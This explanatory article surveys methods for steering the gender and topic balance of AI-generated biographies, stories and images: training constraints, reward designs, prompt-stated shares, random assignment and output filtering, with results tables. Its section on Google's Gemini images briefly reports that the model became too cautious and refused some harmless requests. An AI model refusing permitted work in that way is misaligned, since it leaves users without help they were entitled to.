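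Other versions were meant to produce biographies from only one field, with 50% of them about women. The share about women rose to 37.7% in the business version, 36.6% in art, 31.9% in sport and 28.8% in science. Only 74.7% of the science version's biographies were about scientists.

In another test, Khalifa and colleagues set targets for topics instead of gender. Science and art each had a target of 40%. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20%, and art from about 10% to 32%. Sport fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its target of 10%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that the method can control topics as well as gender. A developer could control both at once with a feature such as "about a woman and about science", which the researchers did not try.

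### What one overall constraint does to subtopics

A single constraint on the overall share of women multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor in every subtopic s:

p(woman | s) / p(man | s) = e^λ × a(woman | s) / a(man | s).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 biographies of scientists, half about physicists and half about biologists. Women are 4% of the physicists and 20% of the biologists, or 12% overall. The original odds of a woman are 12/88 and the target odds are 1, so e^λ is 88/12, or about 7.33. Applying the factor and scaling the total back to 1,000 gives:

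| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists, before | 20 | 480 | 4% |
| Biologists, before | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Physicists, after | 83 | 273 | 23% |
| Biologists, after | 417 | 227 | 65% |

There are now 500 women and 500 men, but women are still a minority of the physicists and have become a majority of the biologists. The share of biographies about biologists has also grown from 50% to 64%, because more of them gained probability.

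The topic distribution for each gender has not changed. About 17% of the women and 55% of the men are still physicists, and the total variation between the two distributions is still 0.38. Mutual information rises from 0.05 to 0.12 bits because it also depends on the mix of genders. A model can therefore meet an overall gender target exactly without becoming any less likely to give women and men different subjects.

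Adding a constraint that keeps the two fields equally common would raise the factor to 9.80 and make women 29% of the physicists and 71% of the biologists. An even split in both fields needs a separate constraint for each, with a factor of 24 for physicists and 4 for biologists. A real-world target would also need separate constraints unless the model were wrong by the same factor in every field.

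Gadhia and colleagues found a similar-looking change in OLMo 3 after post-training, but there is no evidence that the developers imposed such a constraint.

### Later training methods

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, set a separate constraint for each profession. They used Gemma 2 9B, which made only 18% of the lawyers in its children's stories women. They scored each story 1 for a female main character, −1 for a male one and 0 if the gender was unclear, and aimed for an average of zero. Their more effective method minimised

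(average score − target)² + w × KL(p ‖ a),

where p is the model in training and a smaller w allows larger changes to the original model.

This method left less than a third as much imbalance as the method of Khalifa and colleagues, though it changed the model more. The researchers also tested six professions they had left out of training. The imbalance shrank significantly in four and grew in two, so the correction can carry over to professions outside the training set, but not reliably. Because unclear gender scores zero, a model that left out every character's gender would also count as perfectly balanced, although the KL term discourages such a large change.

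Jiang and colleagues added a marker for each gender and trained the model to begin each output with one. They trained it to produce the markers in the target proportions and to write text that matched the marker. The next table gives the results for American occupations with a target of 50% women. The error is the average distance from the target share, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 means one gender every time.

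| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, naming a gender | Qwen2.5 7B, stories | Llama 3.1 8B, naming a gender | Llama 3.1 8B, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.306 | 0.38 | 0.356 | 0.38 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.409 | 0.35 | 0.237 | 0.35 |
| Training on balanced examples | 0.051 | 0.37 | 0.049 | 0.37 |
| DPO | 0.500 | 0.36 | 0.500 | 0.35 |
| Gender markers | 0.061 | 0.38 | 0.091 | 0.37 |

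The markers and the balanced examples both worked well when the model only had to name a gender, but had almost no effect on stories about a day in someone's working life. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations are harder to override in long texts. Smith and colleagues had more success with stories, perhaps because they measured the gender balance of the model's own stories during training.

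Matching recorded shares was also difficult. Women are 21% of American software developers in the data that Jiang and colleagues used, but the original model named a woman only 8% of the time. Training on examples that followed the recorded shares lowered this to 2%, and DPO lowered it to zero. The marker method reduced this kind of exaggeration of gender imbalances.

Kulkarni and colleagues made the reward depend on the other outputs. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, and a program sorts them into categories. In the simplest version, a reply in category z earns

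R(z) = target share of z − share of z in the group.

If 12 of 16 stories are about men and the target is half, each story about a woman earns 0.25 and each story about a man earns −0.25. At an even split, all the rewards are zero, so the reward doesn't push the model past the target. In tests on natural and programming languages, the method moved the shares towards the targets, with some trade-off in accuracy. *HoloFair (2026)* applies a similar reward to people in generated images.

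The method can't reward a category that never appears. If women were 4% of the characters, about half of all groups of 16 stories would contain no women. Kulkarni and colleagues dealt with this by first training the model on examples from every category.

These experiments did not test gender, but the same reward could be used to set the distribution of topics directly. For example, the categories could be the subjects of bedtime stories, with each subject given the same target share in stories for daughters as in stories for sons.

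### Stating the shares in a prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can ask for the desired share of each topic in the prompt. This rarely works, because the model writes each reply without seeing the others. It would have to choose topics at random with the right probabilities, and post-trained models are bad at this.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. In the OLMo 2 family, the average total variation distance from the target distributions rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 in the final model.

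In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) found the same problem with gender. They sent each of six models 1,000 separate requests to describe a person in a coat, with instructions that 50.5% of the people should be women. The share of women ranged from 25.0% for GPT-4o to 97.2% for Llama 4 Scout, and no model came within ten percentage points of the target. The requests also specified distributions for ethnicity, height and coat colour, which may have made the task harder, but Jang and colleagues saw the same failure with a single choice between two letters.

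GPT-4o could, however, describe the distributions it failed to produce. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of examples or a set of probabilities in one reply, the average total variation from the target was only 0.03. A developer could therefore ask for the probabilities once and have a program make each draw. *String Seed of Thought (2025)* proposes keeping the draw inside the model, which first writes a random string and then uses it to choose.

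### Assigning the gender at random

If a program randomly picks a character's gender and adds it to each prompt, the model only has to follow an instruction about one character. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with several others on LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right.

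The order in which the software fills the blanks can change the gender balance of the characters. LLaDA gave a 66% probability that the manager in a story would be a woman, but with its default software, only 21% of the managers were women. At each step, the software proposes a word for every blank and keeps the most probable proposals, so it is more likely to discard the less common pronoun and draw again.

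Che and colleagues generated 20 stories for each of 180 prompts about 60 occupations. These are the results for LLaDA, with fluency rated by another language model on a five-point scale:

| Method | Distance from 50% women, in percentage points | Change in fluency | Stories that remark on the character's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 11.6 | – | 0.3% |
| Instruction not to infer gender from the job | 10.6 | −0.03 | 0.2% |
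| Adjusted pronoun probabilities | 4.6 | −0.09 | 0.2% |
| Random gender in the prompt | 0.4 | −0.55 | 3.4% |
| Random pronoun placed first | 0.6 | +0.42 | 0.3% |

The instruction weakened the link between gender and occupation, but mainly because about half of the stories then left out the character's gender. Randomly assigning gender in the prompt met the target almost exactly, but the stories were less fluent and more often treated the character's gender as unusual. In one example, the story about a female mechanic just repeated that she was a woman mechanic.

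Stating the gender also changed what the stories were about. Che and colleagues removed gendered words, matched the stories by the character's gender, and trained a classifier to distinguish stories with a stated gender from the default ones. It scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The stories with a stated gender had more words describing the character, such as "loved" and "married", or a daily routine, such as "breakfast".

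The last method in the table avoids most of these problems by putting "she" or "he" into one of the blanks before the model writes anything else. It came within 1.4 percentage points of an even split in both models, and the classifier's score for LLaDA was lower, at 0.72. Most chatbots write from left to right, so they can't use this method in the same form, but they may also need it less. Che and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model, followed the gender in the prompt in 99.9% of stories and remarked on it in only 0.6%.

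When generating a batch of outputs, a developer can set fixed quotas for each group instead of drawing groups at random. *Who Defines Fairness? (2026)* does this for images by dividing the planned number of images among groups according to a declared target, which can be an even split or a distribution closer to outside statistics.

To control the subjects as well as the genders, the program would have to draw the two independently. A bedtime-story app could pick adventure, friendship or school with the same probabilities for daughters and sons, but the subtopics and details that the model adds could still differ by gender.

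### Filtering the outputs

Filtering leaves the model unchanged and discards some of its outputs. *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI (2026)* illustrates this with an imaginary image generator that depicts 75% of engineers as men. Once images of men fill half of the planned set, the filter removes any more that the generator produces.

The rarer the under-represented gender is, the more outputs the developer has to discard. An even split can include at most twice as many outputs as there are women, so the developer could keep half of the engineers in this example, but only 8% if 4% of them were women. The program also has to identify each engineer's gender correctly.

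An overall quota has the same effect on subtopics as a single constraint. If the developer kept the biographies of all 120 women among the 1,000 scientists and of 120 randomly chosen men, women would again be about 23% of the physicists and 65% of the biologists. Separate quotas for each field would give an even split between women and men in both and still keep 240 biographies, but only 40 would be about physicists. Also requiring equal numbers of physicists and biologists would leave 80 biographies.

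### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's ability to generate images of people, about three weeks after launching it. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which made sense for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", including particular historical settings, and some of the images were inaccurate or offensive. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

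Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, did not say how the tuning worked, so we can't tell from the episode which technical method was at fault. But his explanation suggests that the same adjustment affected requests that needed different targets. For example, a range of people can suit a request for an unspecified football team but not a request for a named historical team. Setting a separate target for each occupation would not solve this, because the right target can also depend on the period, the place and the people the user has already described.

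Image generators can depict one gender far more often than another even when the prompt doesn't specify gender. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People (2026)* tested two newer systems with four neutral prompts. Men made up less than 15% of the people that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image generated for each prompt. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 mostly generated men, except when the prompt used the word "someone".
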